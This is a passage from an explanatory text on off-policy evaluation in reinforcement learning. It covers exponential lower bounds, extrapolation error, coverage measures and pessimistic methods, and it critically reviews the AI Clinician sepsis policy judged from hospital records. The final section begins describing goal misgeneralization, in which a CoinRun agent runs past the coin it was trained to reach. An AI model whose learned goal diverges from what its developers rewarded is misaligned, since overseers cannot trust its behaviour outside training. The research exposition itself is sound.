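With eight features and ten steps, their construction has four ordinary states and one special state at each step. From an ordinary state, action A leads to the special state of the next step, and action B leads to the ordinary state with the same number. From the special state, both actions lead to the next special state. The records contain every ordinary state and both actions equally often, but never the special state. The new policy starts in the special state, so it stays in special states for all ten steps.

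Each of the eight combinations of ordinary state and action has its own feature, which is 1 for that combination and 0 for the others. The special state has 1/2 on each of the four features that belong to action A. Its value is therefore half the sum of action A's values in the four ordinary states. If those four values are equal, the special state's value is twice each of them.

Now compare two worlds. In both, the ordinary states pay nothing until the last step, when they pay +1 or −1 at random.

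- In the first world, +1 and −1 are equally likely, and the special states pay nothing. The new policy's value is 0.
- In the second world, the average payment at the last step is 1/1,024. The special states pay 1/2 at the first step, 1/4 at the second and so on, and the new policy's value is 1.

The records contain no special states, so the evaluator can distinguish the two cases only by whether +1 comes up 50% or 50.05% of the time at the last step. This takes on the order of $4^{10}$, or about a million, observations. With twenty steps, it takes on the order of a trillion. A single run of the new policy would distinguish them at the first step, where it would earn either 1/2 or nothing.

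A common way to estimate such values is to work backwards from the last step, using each step's estimates to calculate those of the step before. Suppose the estimate for the last special state is wrong by 0.001. All four ordinary states at step nine lead to it under action A, so their estimates have the same error. The estimate for the special state at step nine is half the sum of those four, so its error is 0.002. The error keeps doubling with each step back and reaches 0.512 at the first step. In general, it grows by a factor of $\sqrt{d/2}$ per step.

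Over many datasets these errors would average out, so the method is unbiased, but its variance grows exponentially with the number of steps. By the theorem, no method can avoid this on every problem of this kind. The situation is still better than in the two towns, because unlimited data would reveal the policy's value.

These data lack the only states that matter, but *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Fundamental Barriers for Value Function Approximation* (Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2021) gives a construction without that flaw. Its data contain every reachable state and action at least 1/16 as often as any policy would meet it at any given step. The learner also has a list of two candidate value functions, which always includes the true one. Even so, the number of samples needed to find a good policy grows at least as fast as the cube root of the number of states, and the construction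 extends to policy evaluation. This matters little if there are fifty states, but a policy that works from camera images can meet a practically unlimited number.

The difficulty there comes from too much coverage, because the data also include states that no policy can reach, and these create misleading correlations with the states that matter. Such data are somewhat artificial, so Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues also prove a slightly weaker result for data that real policies could have produced.

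### Perfect records of the wrong places

Zanette (2020), in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Batch Reinforcement Learning*, removes sampling error. The evaluator sees the exact reward and transition probabilities for every state and action in the data. Someone who knows every possible environment, but not which one is real, chooses the best possible data in advance. The number of records needed can still grow roughly as $(1/(1-\gamma))^d$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor for later rewards and $d$ is the number of features. With $\gamma=0.99$ and 21 features, the bound exceeds ten trillion records.

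The cause is bootstrapping, which means calculating the value of one state from the estimated value of the next. Suppose a recorded state has a single feature equal to 0.9, pays nothing and always leads to an unrecorded state whose feature is 1. With a discount of 0.9, the record gives the equation

$$0.9\,\theta = 0 + 0.9\times\theta,$$

which is true for every $\theta$. The evaluator knows exactly what happens in the recorded state and has learned nothing about its value. In *A Variant of the Wang-Foster-Kakade Lower Bound for the Discounted Setting* (2020), Amortila, Jiang and Xie confirm that two states and one feature are enough to make evaluation impossible with infinite data.

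In one of Zanette's constructions, the learner can take a safe action worth 1/2 or choose from a continuous range of others, which give no reward except possibly in one tiny region. The best action in that region is worth 1 in total in one environment and nothing in its twin. The region could be in exponentially many places, so a dataset of manageable size will miss at least one of them. The transition probabilities elsewhere reveal where the region is, but not whether it contains a reward. The learner can therefore tell which experiment would settle the question, but cannot run it with fixed data. A learner who can act needs only $d+1$ one-step policies, again with exact feedback.

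### High values for actions nobody tried

These constructions are deliberately hard, but a related problem appears in ordinary learning. Many methods train a neural network to predict values by making its outputs consistent from one step to the next:

$$Q(s,a)\approx r+\gamma\,Q(s',\pi(s')).$$

The next state $s'$ is in the records, but the new policy may choose an action there that the records don't include. The network still returns a number for that action, and Fujimoto and colleagues call the resulting mistake extrapolation error. The error spreads to earlier states through the same equation.

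Choosing the action with the highest estimated value makes the problem worse. Suppose ten untried actions are all worth 0, and the network's errors for them are independent with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the ten estimates will be about 1.5 on average, and the policy will take the action with that estimate. If the policy were acting in the world, it would try the action, receive a lower reward than estimated and correct the estimate, but it can't do this with fixed data.

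Fujimoto and colleagues showed this with Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. They trained DDPG, a standard method, on three kinds of data and each time compared the learned policy with the one that had collected the data.

- **Varied data.** The records held a million steps from a learner that had acted with a lot of random noise.
- **Shared data.** Two learners trained on the same records with the same algorithm, but only one of them chose the actions.
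- **Expert data.** A trained policy had recorded a million steps of skilled movement.

The learner that could not act did significantly worse in all three cases. With shared data, it did worse in every trial, although both learners had trained on the same data. With expert data, it soon began choosing actions the expert had not taken, and its value estimates diverged. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) later compared methods on Atari games and also found that those that did not account for this kind of error did poorly on data from a single policy.

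A developer should therefore be wary of a high predicted value if the policy was trained to maximise that prediction. Checking the prediction on held-out records helps with random noise, but held-out records from the same source are usually missing the same actions as the training data.

### Measuring coverage

The lower bounds leave room for guarantees under stronger assumptions, and most of these involve a coverage coefficient. The basic version is

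$$C_\pi=\max_{s,a}\frac{d^\pi(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)},$$

where $d^\pi(s,a)$ is the share of its time that the new policy spends taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $\mu(s,a)$ is the share of the data with that combination. If a certain kind of skid makes up 1% of the new policy's driving and 0.01% of the records, $C_\pi$ is at least 100. In the two towns it is infinite. Uehara and Sun (2021), in *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage*, distinguish full coverage, where the coefficient is bounded for every policy, from partial coverage, where it is bounded for one good policy. They consider full coverage unrealistic in large problems.

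An evaluator cannot generally calculate $C_\pi$ from the data, because finding $d^\pi$ requires running the new policy or relying on a model of the world.

She can check some conditions on features. Wang and colleagues give a guarantee that depends on the ratio of the features' spread one step ahead under the new policy to their spread in the data. She can calculate this ratio by running the policy on the recorded next states. In the ten-step construction it is at least 4 at every step, so she would have seen the problem. But the ratios multiply, so even 1.1 per step becomes about 14,000 over 100 steps.

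*Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) defines a less demanding coefficient. It measures how much more inconsistent a candidate value function can be from one step to the next in the new policy's situations than in the data. It is never larger than the basic coefficient, because differences between situations don't raise it unless some candidate value function is sensitive to them. *A Unifying View of Coverage in Linear Off-Policy Evaluation* (Amortila and Jiang, 2026) proposes another measure, which accounts for how features change from one step to the next. This measure gives error bounds when the evaluator assumes only that the new policy's value is linear in the features, and it reduces to several older measures under stronger assumptions.

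All of these guarantees still depend on some version of realizability, which is an assumption about places outside the data. A formula can fit every trip on the main road and still be wrong about the lane. Many also require completeness, which means that calculating the values one step earlier from any candidate value function gives a function that is also a candidate. Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues point out that adding a single function to the candidates can break this condition, so a larger network is not necessarily safer, even though it can represent more functions.

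### Assuming the worst about what is missing

If the data cannot settle the value of an action, a cautious developer can assume that it is low. Theorists call this pessimism. The method of Xie and colleagues collects all candidate value functions $f$ that are roughly consistent with the records for a given policy, takes the lowest value any of them gives at the start, and chooses the policy for which this lowest value is highest:

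$$\hat\pi=\arg\max_{\pi}\;\min_{f\in\mathcal F_\pi} f(s_0,\pi).$$

Here $\mathcal F_\pi$ is the set of consistent candidates and $s_0$ is the starting state. In the delivery example, every consistent candidate gives the main road a value of 0.5, while values for the lane range from 0 to 1. The method therefore selects the main road. If the bridge is sound, the company gets 0.5 less per trip than it would by taking the lane.

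Xie and colleagues prove that the chosen policy does nearly as well as any policy the data cover, even if the data do not cover everything. They assume approximate realizability and completeness. They also need a threshold for "roughly consistent" that depends on how far the best candidate is from the truth, which the evaluator does not know. Uehara and Sun avoid completeness by using candidate models of the environment instead of value functions. One of those models must be correct, which researchers usually consider a stronger requirement than having a correct value function.

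Pessimism helps a developer choose a policy that stays where the data are informative. It helps less with judging an existing policy, but an evaluator can still use the range of values consistent with the data. A range of 0 to 1 for the lane shows that the records do not determine the answer. If the true value function is among the consistent candidates, an estimate within the range cannot be off by more than the range's width.

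Fujimoto and colleagues' remedy, called BCQ, restricts the policy to actions that resemble recorded ones. In all their tasks, it matched or outperformed the policy that had collected the data. Ni and colleagues object that such caution is a drawback if the policy will keep learning after release, because actions it has learned never to take may be hard to recover.

### Lower bounds with a stated confidence

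A release reviewer may care less about the best estimate than about a floor: a value that the new policy will reach or exceed with, say, 95% confidence. One way to get it is to take the average of the recorded rewards after applying importance weights and subtract a margin for chance. If total rewards lie between 0 and $R$, Hoeffding's inequality gives

$$J(\pi)\;\ge\;\bar X-w_{\max}R\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

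with probability at least $1-\delta$. $\bar X$ is the weighted average, $w_{\max}$ is the largest possible weight, and $n$ is the number of independent sequences.

If each of the bakery's 600 months of coin tosses had only three decisions, the largest weight would be 8 and the margin about $0.4R$. With twenty decisions, the margin is about $52{,}000R$. The bound is still correct but useless, because the value cannot be below 0 anyway. More refined inequalities reduce the margin when large weights are rare, but they cannot provide evidence about sequences that never occurred.

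This lower bound remains valid even without coverage. Sequences that the logging policy could never produce contribute nothing to the average, and when no reward is negative, leaving them out can only lower it. For the policy that always takes the lane, the bound is therefore 0 or less, which holds in both towns. If an accident could give a reward of −1,000, the evaluator must first add 1,000 to every reward to make them all non-negative, so she has to know in advance how bad the worst outcome could be.

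The bound also assumes that the sequences are independent, the environment will not change and the logging probabilities are correct. She can verify the probabilities only if software chose the actions and saved the probability of each one. If people chose the actions, she has to estimate the probabilities, and she cannot use the records to rule out unobserved confounders.

### Choosing among estimators

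Several popular estimators avoid the exponential growth of importance weights by fitting a value function or a model of the environment. These estimators have their own settings, such as network size and learning rate, which can change their estimates. *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) calls this a chicken-and-egg problem, because developers use the estimators to choose settings for training policies and then need something else to choose settings for the estimators.

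Their method, LSTD-Tournament, starts with $m$ candidate value functions $Q_1,\dots,Q_m$ for the new policy and gives each a loss:

$$L(Q_i)=\max_{k}\left|\,\mathbb E_\mu\big[Q_k(s,a)\,\big(Q_i(s,a)-r-\gamma Q_i(s',\pi)\big)\big]\right|.$$

The inner bracket is the gap between a candidate's value at one step and the reward plus the candidate's discounted value at the next step. For the true value function, this gap averages zero for every recorded state and action, so multiplying it by another candidate's values still gives an average of zero. The method chooses the candidate with the smallest loss. Squaring the gaps, which may seem simpler, would penalise a correct function whenever the next state is partly random.

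If the true value function is among the candidates and a coverage condition holds, the error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, so halving it takes four times as much data. BVFT, the earlier method this one builds on, needs sixteen times as much. Liu, Zhao and colleagues also report promising results on Hopper, from experiments they call preliminary.

The evaluator can estimate the coverage condition for each pair of candidates, but the data cannot confirm that any of them is right. In the delivery example, a candidate that gives the lane a value of 1 and another that gives it 0 both have zero loss. A careful evaluator would notice that the coverage condition fails for this pair, but only because she had included both candidates.

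### Hard cases and ordinary ones

The exponential lower bounds apply to the hardest problems in a class, so errors need not double at every step for a particular delivery policy or robot. Wang and colleagues chose the features of the special states so that errors would grow, but in other problems the errors may stay small or shrink. An evaluator can always estimate the logging policy's value by averaging its recorded rewards, and a policy that rarely departs from the logging policy is also fairly easy to evaluate.

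Ordinary problems can still be difficult. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a broad introduction to the field, describes off-policy evaluation as possible but often biased or high in variance. Fujimoto and colleagues' learners failed on a standard simulated robot that was not designed to make them fail. Liu, Zhao and colleagues note that earlier researchers had reported good results with fitted estimators. In their own preliminary work, however, fitted Q-evaluation, one of the most popular of these estimators, often diverged on policies trained by a common pessimistic method.

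Good results on such benchmarks are evidence that an estimator can work on similar tasks. Researchers could check those estimates by running the policy in the simulator and measuring the reward it earned. An evaluator who has only the records cannot do this before release.

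## A sepsis treatment policy judged from hospital records

Hospitals cannot try an untested policy on patients just to see what reward it earns, so medical researchers often begin with records of earlier care. One of the best-known studies of this kind concerns sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors support patients' circulation with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. Too much of either can do harm, and doctors vary widely in how much they give and when.

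Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, trained a policy for these two treatments and called it the AI Clinician. They concluded that the value of its choices was "on average reliably higher" than that of human clinicians' choices. This conclusion rested entirely on records, because the policy had never treated anyone.

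### From hospital stays to 750 states

The training data came from MIMIC-III, a database of admissions to a teaching hospital in Boston, and included 17,083 admissions of patients with sepsis. For the final test, Komorowski and colleagues used a separate Philips database with 79,073 admissions to 128 intensive care units across the United States. They divided up to 72 hours of each stay into four-hour steps, so each stay had at most about 18 treatment decisions.

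They built the policy as follows:

1. For each step they collected 48 variables, such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results. A clustering algorithm sorted these summaries into 750 groups, and each group became a state.
2. They sorted the fluid volume and the highest vasopressor dose in each step into five levels, one for no treatment and four for increasing doses. The two treatments together give 25 possible actions.
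3. They counted how often each action in each state led to each next state, leaving out transitions that occurred fewer than five times. These counts gave them an estimate of how patients respond to treatment.
4. They assigned a reward of +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not, with a discount of 0.99 per step. A standard algorithm then found the action with the highest expected reward in each state.

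Komorowski and colleagues repeated this 500 times, each time training on a different random 80% of the Boston patients and evaluating the policy on the other 20%. They kept the policy with the highest 95% lower confidence bound on its value. On average, it recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors had given. In the Philips database, doctors gave vasopressors 17% of the time, while the policy would have given them 30% of the time.

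### An estimate close to the maximum

Komorowski and colleagues estimated the policy's value using importance weights, which they divided by their average to reduce the variance. A single disagreement between clinician and policy would normally reduce a patient's weight to zero, so they evaluated a softened version of the policy that takes the recommended action 99% of the time and some other action the remaining 1%.

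On the Philips data, the median estimate was 84.5 for the AI Clinician and 56.9 for the doctors. That database did not record survival at 90 days, so these estimates are based on deaths in hospital.

Without the discount, a value of 84.5 would mean that about 8% of patients die. With the discount, the reward for a survivor shrinks from 100 to about 87 over 14 steps, roughly the average length of a recorded stay in Boston, so an average of 84.5 would mean that only 1% or 2% die. If the Philips stays were shorter, the implied mortality is between that and 8%. The actual hospital mortality was 16.4%. Komorowski and colleagues point out that attempts to find new treatments for sepsis had failed for 10 to 15 years, so an estimate that adjusting two old treatments would at least halve mortality needs strong evidence.

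### Counting the patients behind an estimate

When patients have unequal weights, the number of records in the database overstates how much evidence there is. Statisticians use the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted patients who would give an estimate of about the same precision:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

Suppose a hospital has records of 100 patients. In 95 cases, doctors departed from the new policy at some point, so those patients have a weight of zero. The other five have weights of 8, 1, 1, 1 and 1. The weights add up to 12 and their squares to 68, so the effective sample size is 144/68, or about 2.1. If only one of the five died, the estimated mortality is 1/12, or 8%, if that patient had a weight of 1, and 8/12, or 67%, if that patient had the weight of 8.

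When all the non-zero weights are equal, the formula counts the patients who have them. *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2019) uses "effective sample size" in this simpler sense, for the number of patients whose actual treatment agreed with the proposed policy. That number falls quickly as the number of decisions grows, as it did with the baker's coin tosses.

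In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) used the Boston records to train their own sepsis policy, with 750 states and 25 actions, and test it on 3,855 patients. On average, only 25 of them had a non-zero weight. These patients also had unusually short stays, averaging 3.7 steps compared with 13 for the whole group. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common action matched only 167 patients. If all 25 patients had survived, the rule of three would still give an upper limit on mortality of about 12%, and that limit would apply only to patients with similarly short stays.

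This was not the AI Clinician itself. The softened evaluation gives every patient some weight, but nearly all the weight still goes to the patients with the fewest disagreements. If the 1% is spread evenly over the 24 other actions, each has a probability of about 0.0004, so one disagreement makes a patient's weight about 2,400 times smaller than full agreement would, other things being equal.

Three of the AI Clinician's five authors, Komorowski, Celi and Faisal, also co-wrote both papers by Gottesman and colleagues. The developers therefore recognised the problem of the small effective sample too.

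### A policy of giving nothing

Komorowski and colleagues also estimated the value of a policy that never gives either treatment. In *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) noticed that this policy scored higher than the doctors in most of the 500 models. They suspected the evaluation method, since it was implausible that hospitals should stop treating sepsis.

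In their reply, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) explained that the weighting discards patients who received any drug, which leaves the healthiest ones. They denied that the AI Clinician's score had the same bias. They argued that a policy that benefited from this bias would mostly recommend no treatment, whereas theirs recommends more vasopressor than doctors give.

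This reply is only partly convincing. It shows that the AI Clinician's policy differs from giving no treatment, but the bias comes from which patients happen to match a policy, and any policy can match an unusual group. The 25 patients in the other experiment had short stays even though that policy did give treatment. Komorowski and colleagues wrote that they saw no sign that the AI policy favoured the least sick patients. Comparing the highly weighted patients with the rest, by severity and length of stay, would be better evidence.

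Jeter and colleagues also overstated part of their case when they suggested that the AI Clinician could learn to "game the system" by disagreeing with doctors about difficult patients. The policy learned from the estimated transitions between states, without importance weights, so the weights could influence it only through the choice of one model out of 500. That choice still favours policies whose scores are too high by luck or bias. Testing on the Philips data corrects for luck, because the data come from different patients, but using the same method on similar records may repeat the bias.

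The choice of estimator also mattered in the experiments by Gottesman and colleagues. One estimator made their learned policy look better than the doctors, but with another that advantage disappeared and giving no treatment seemed best. The first estimator relied partly on a fitted model of patients. On its own, that model predicted a value of about 70, although with their discount a value of 50 already meant that nobody died.

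### Reasons the records leave out

More patients would reduce the errors from a small sample, but they would not remove the bias from unobserved confounders. In a hospital, these are often things that doctors see at the bedside but nobody enters in the database.

Suppose 200 patients have identical records and belong to the same state, but 100 of them look sicker to doctors at the bedside. Vasopressors reduce mortality from 40% to 30% among the sicker-looking patients and from 10% to 5% among the others. The doctors give vasopressors to 80 of the sicker-looking patients and 20 of the others.

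| | Treated patients | Untreated patients |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths among those who look worse | 24 of 80 | 8 of 20 |
| Deaths among the others | 1 of 20 | 8 of 80 |
| Total | 25 of 100 | 16 of 100 |

According to the records, mortality is 25% if everyone is treated and 16% if nobody is, but the true figures are 17.5% and 25%. The evaluator would therefore prefer treating nobody, which is the worse policy. With data from two million patients, she would reach the same conclusion more confidently.

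The bias can go in either direction. The 2019 guidelines give the example of very sick patients who receive fluids earlier than others and still die more often. Gottesman and colleagues warn that the problem is harder with a sequence of decisions than with one, because each decision can have its own unrecorded reasons. No statistical test can establish that the records contain every reason, so they recommend asking clinicians what information guides their decisions.

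A developer can also create confounding by discarding information that the hospital recorded. Grouping patients into 750 states can put a patient who has been improving in the same state as one who has been getting worse. Gottesman and colleagues repeated the clustering from different random starting points, keeping the data and learning algorithm the same. The resulting policies agreed with the original on only 26% of treatment choices with 100 states and 14% with 200.

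In a related check, Komorowski and colleagues kept one AI policy fixed and estimated the doctors' policy with 500 different clusterings. The AI policy's lower confidence bound was above the doctors' upper bound in 66.4% of them. In the other 33.6%, the confidence intervals overlapped or the doctors' interval was higher.

### Recommendations that look wrong to a doctor

Some problems are visible in the recommendations themselves. The learned policies that Gottesman and colleagues examined tended to advise minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all such patients had received aggressive treatment, and many had died. Because the algorithm had almost no data on such patients without treatment, it overestimated the value of minimal treatment, as Fujimoto and colleagues' learners overestimated the value of untried actions for a simulated robot.

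The AI Clinician had some protection against this error because it left out rare transitions. In their reply, Komorowski and colleagues report that more than 5% of the recorded decisions matched the recommended action in 513 of the 750 states. The share was 5% or lower in the other 237, nearly a third of all states.

They also used their transition model to simulate 2.5 million patient stays under the doctors' policy and obtained a mortality of 22.47%, against 22.5% in the data. This close agreement shows that the model reproduces mortality under the care it was fitted to, but it doesn't test the model's predictions under different care, which the AI Clinician's value depends on.

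Jeter and colleagues tried to examine individual patients' treatment. They did not yet have the original code, so they built their own version with one-hour steps, using data from 5,366 Boston patients who had received both treatments. One graph shows a patient whose blood pressure stayed below the recommended minimum of 65 mmHg for much of a 15-hour period while their version advised no treatment. Komorowski and colleagues objected that this was a different model, trained on different patients, and that a single "cherry-picked" case proves nothing. They also found it strange that the patient's doctors had tolerated a pressure of 50 mmHg for more than ten hours.

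These objections are fair, but Jeter and colleagues also identified a weakness that doesn't depend on their re-creation. A patient's blood pressure can collapse and return to normal with a vasopressor within a single four-hour step. The summary for that step may then show normal pressure together with a vasopressor, and a policy could learn to give the drug to patients with normal pressure. Komorowski and colleagues accepted that four hours is coarse and called it an initial compromise with the available data.

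### Survival when doctors happened to agree

The original paper also made an argument that is easier to understand than importance weights. In the Philips data, mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were closest to the AI Clinician's recommendations and rose the further doses were above or below them, producing a U-shaped graph.

Gottesman and colleagues drew the same kind of graph for their own learned policy and got a similar U-shaped curve. They also got U-shaped curves for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anyone. For vasopressors, the three curves were indistinguishable.

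The graph for the no-treatment policy shows only that sicker patients receive higher doses and die more often. The other graphs resemble it because of how the developers grouped the doses. Most recorded doses are small and a few are very large, so three of the four non-zero levels are close to zero on the graph. Almost any policy therefore appears to recommend low doses, and the patients furthest from its recommendations are those who received very high ones. The AI Clinician used the same kind of dose levels, so its U-shaped graph is weak evidence for the policy.

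In their reply, Komorowski and colleagues pointed out another flaw in the graph. It uses each patient's average difference from the recommended dose, so someone who received a litre more fluid than the policy recommended and later a litre less counts as having followed it perfectly.

The AI Clinician's developers described it as a proof of concept that was "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device, and said it needed prospective testing in a study that follows new patients. The 2018 paper had also called for clinical trials. This position is more modest than the paper's claim of reliably higher value.

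### Showing clinicians the most influential records

Gottesman and a partly different group of colleagues then proposed a way for clinicians to check an estimate without reading thousands of records. Gottesman, Futoma and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning by Highlighting Influential Transitions*, look for the few recorded steps that most affect the result. A transition is one such step: the patient's state, the treatment, the reward and the next state. Its influence is the change in the estimated value when the evaluator removes it,

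$$I_j=\hat v_{-j}-\hat v ,$$

where $\hat v$ is the estimate from all the data and $\hat v_{-j}$ is the estimate without transition $j$. If a policy's estimated value is 40 and falls to 28 when one four-hour step is missing, the influence is −12, or 30% of the estimate in size.

The evaluator sets a threshold, and clinicians review every transition above it. They judge whether the treatment would usually lead to the recorded result in such a patient. A sudden recovery in the records might instead come from a faulty sensor, a typing error or a treatment missing from the database. If the clinicians reject a transition, the evaluator can remove it and repeat the calculation, restrict the result to patients whose estimates don't depend on it, or declare the estimate unreliable.

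Removing each transition in turn and refitting the whole model would take too long, so Gottesman and colleagues derived exact formulas for several common estimators. They also reduced the clinicians' work. When a chain of steps leads to one unusually good outcome, every step has a large influence, so they show the clinicians only one.

In some cases, the evaluator does not need a clinician. An influential transition may lead to a state where no similar patient received the action that the policy would choose next. The estimate then depends on a sequence whose next step is missing from the data, and Gottesman and colleagues conclude that the policy cannot be evaluated from those records. Researchers can still use the gap to decide what kind of data to collect.

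They tried the method on a cancer simulator and, with practising clinicians, on intensive care records of patients with acute low blood pressure. They report that it can reveal limitations in an evaluation and make the result more robust, but caution that an estimate with no influential transitions may still be wrong.

Removing any one of the 200 patients with identical records changes the estimated mortality by less than one percentage point, so none would stand out. A clinician who reviewed their records anyway would find ordinary patients with believable outcomes, because the bedside observations that caused the bias are missing from the records. This kind of review can reveal that an estimate depends on a few strange cases, but it is much less likely to reveal an error spread across all the records.

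### Testing the policy on four hazards

Clinicians can also review the policy directly by describing dangerous decisions and checking how often it makes them. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), including Komorowski, Gordon and Faisal, did this for the AI Clinician in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*. They used expert opinion and earlier research to define four hazards, then searched 984,269 recorded decision points for situations where each could occur. Blood pressures in the table are averages over the heartbeat, in mmHg. Central venous pressure, measured near the heart, roughly indicates how much fluid is in the circulation.

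| Situation | Hazardous decision | Times it occurred | Doctors' hazardous decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure below 55 | No vasopressor and little or no fluid | 29,089 | 15,630 (54%) |
| Blood pressure above 95 | Maximum vasopressor dose | 118,869 | 2,986 (2.5%) |
| Blood pressure and central venous pressure both low | No fluid | 661 | 356 (54%) |
| Normal blood pressure, but signs of too much fluid | Maximum fluid dose | 9,409 | 3,517 (37%) |

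The AI Clinician would have made significantly fewer hazardous decisions than the doctors in three of the four situations. In the fourth, withholding fluid when both pressures were low, the difference was not significant. This comparison is better evidence about untreated low pressure than the single graph from Jeter and colleagues, because it covers every recorded case and uses the AI Clinician itself. The overall improvement was small, with 20,079 hazardous decisions for the AI Clinician against 21,489 for the doctors, about 7% fewer. Festor and colleagues then trained a new version with a penalty of 30 points for each hazardous decision, which reduced the total to 18,929.

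Some of these decisions may not have been mistakes. When doctors left low blood pressure untreated, the patients tended to be otherwise relatively well, and Festor and colleagues suggest that the doctors may have chosen to tolerate it. They acknowledge that the data may lack the context that explains such decisions, although they selected the data to limit this problem. Because no threshold for low or high pressure is agreed, they also repeated the comparison over a range of values.

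This test covers only situations that the doctors' earlier decisions produced, just as an open-loop test of a driving model covers only situations from recorded driving. Festor and colleagues call their approach necessary but not sufficient.

They also re-estimated the policies' values, and the results are hard to believe. The original AI Clinician scored 99.5, the new version 90 and the doctors 0. If the rewards were still +100 and −100, a score of 0 would mean that about half the doctors' patients died, but 90-day mortality in the original Boston group was 18.9%. A score of 99.5 would mean that almost no patients die under the AI policy.

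Across 2,000 random resamplings of the data, the interquartile range for that score was 99.5 to 99.5. A range this narrow could occur if nearly all the weight falls on patients who survived, because resampling the same records cannot restore deaths that the weighting has removed, so it may not indicate a precise estimate.

### Asking whether the data suit the policy

An evaluator can check whether a dataset is suitable for estimating a policy's value before making the estimate. *When is Off-Policy Evaluation (Reward Modeling) Useful in Contextual Bandits?* (2023) proposes a framework, DataCOPE, that is meant to predict, without deploying the policy, how well evaluation methods will perform for a given dataset and policy.

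DataCOPE does this by separating two sources of uncertainty. Some uncertainty comes from chance. If half the patients who receive a certain dose survive, nobody can predict whether the next patient will, however many records there are. The rest comes from a lack of relevant records, such as when the policy recommends a dose that similar patients hardly ever received. High uncertainty of this second kind indicates a mismatch between the data and the policy. An evaluator can use the results to find the cases that are hardest to evaluate, or to compare ways of collecting new data.

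The same hospital records may therefore be adequate for evaluating a policy that makes small changes to current practice but useless for evaluating one that doubles every dose. Gottesman and colleagues likewise advise evaluating policies that stay close to what doctors already do.

DataCOPE applies to contextual bandits, which are tasks with one decision per case, whereas a sepsis patient may need eighteen decisions. A good match between data and policy also does not rule out hidden confounding. In the example with 200 patients, each treatment has 100 records, so coverage is good, but the estimate still favours the wrong treatment.

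### Vasopressin and the move to trials

Researchers continue to learn sepsis policies from records. A 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, covers such policies alongside simpler tools that only make forecasts. One early model predicted how much fluid patients would need on their second day in intensive care, with 77.8% accuracy. An evaluator can check that forecast against what happened, but the records don't show what would have happened if a policy had changed the treatment.

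Using such a policy to advise doctors would add another unknown, because they would accept some recommendations and reject others. The patient's treatment would then depend on both the doctor and the advice, and old records contain no examples of that. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) studies this question with a survey, alongside a retrospectively evaluated model.

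The most prominent recent case concerns vasopressin, which doctors often add when norepinephrine, the usual first vasopressor, is not enough. The Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock (OVISS) study used reinforcement learning to decide when to start it. *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock*, a 2026 review, reports that the learned strategy started vasopressin at a median norepinephrine dose of about 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute, compared with 0.37 for doctors in practice. The review still describes the best timing as uncertain.

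*ABC’S of AI* (2026), a guide to interpreting such studies for clinicians, compares OVISS with randomized trials. In those trials, the relative risk of death with vasopressin and similar drugs was 0.95 (95% confidence interval 0.87 to 1.04), which is compatible with a modest benefit or none. OVISS found a larger benefit than these results suggest, and the guide advises caution. It also notes that subgroup analyses of an earlier trial and several observational studies support the idea that timing matters. The randomized trials compared giving the drug with not giving it, so they don't contradict a benefit from better timing.

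A randomized trial is now testing the timing directly. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock* (2025) describes a study in 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho. Each hospital alternates between recommending vasopressin early, when the dose of other vasopressors reaches the equivalent of 0.1 micrograms of norepinephrine per kilogram per minute, and recommending it late, at 0.4. The main outcome is death from any cause within 28 days. Because the schedule determines the recommendation, a doctor's unrecorded impression of a patient cannot affect which strategy the patient is assigned, although doctors can still depart from the recommendation.

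The trial compares two fixed thresholds, and the median dose in the OVISS strategy lies between them. A clear advantage for the early threshold would support the general direction of the learned policy. Testing whether the policy's choices for individual patients improve survival would require a trial in which only some doctors receive its recommendations.

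## A game agent whose wrong goal never showed in training

Hospital records cannot show how patients would have responded to treatment they never received. The developer of a video-game agent can run the game to see where any action leads, but can still be wrong about what the agent has learned.

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun, a platform game for testing whether learned policies work on levels they were not trained on. The character starts at the far left of each level and has to get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin at the far right, which is the only source of reward. A program generates each level from a number, so developers can train a policy on some levels and test it on as many new ones as they like.

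Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy on 100,000 of these levels, and it learned to reach the coin reliably. They then tested it on levels with the coin in a random reachable place. The character avoided obstacles as skilfully as before, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

This failure is called goal misgeneralization. The policy keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for something other than what its developers rewarded. The word "goal" only describes behaviour here. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines a policy's behaviour as consistent with a goal if the policy performs the corresponding task well, whether or not the network represents the goal internally.

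### How often the agent missed the coin

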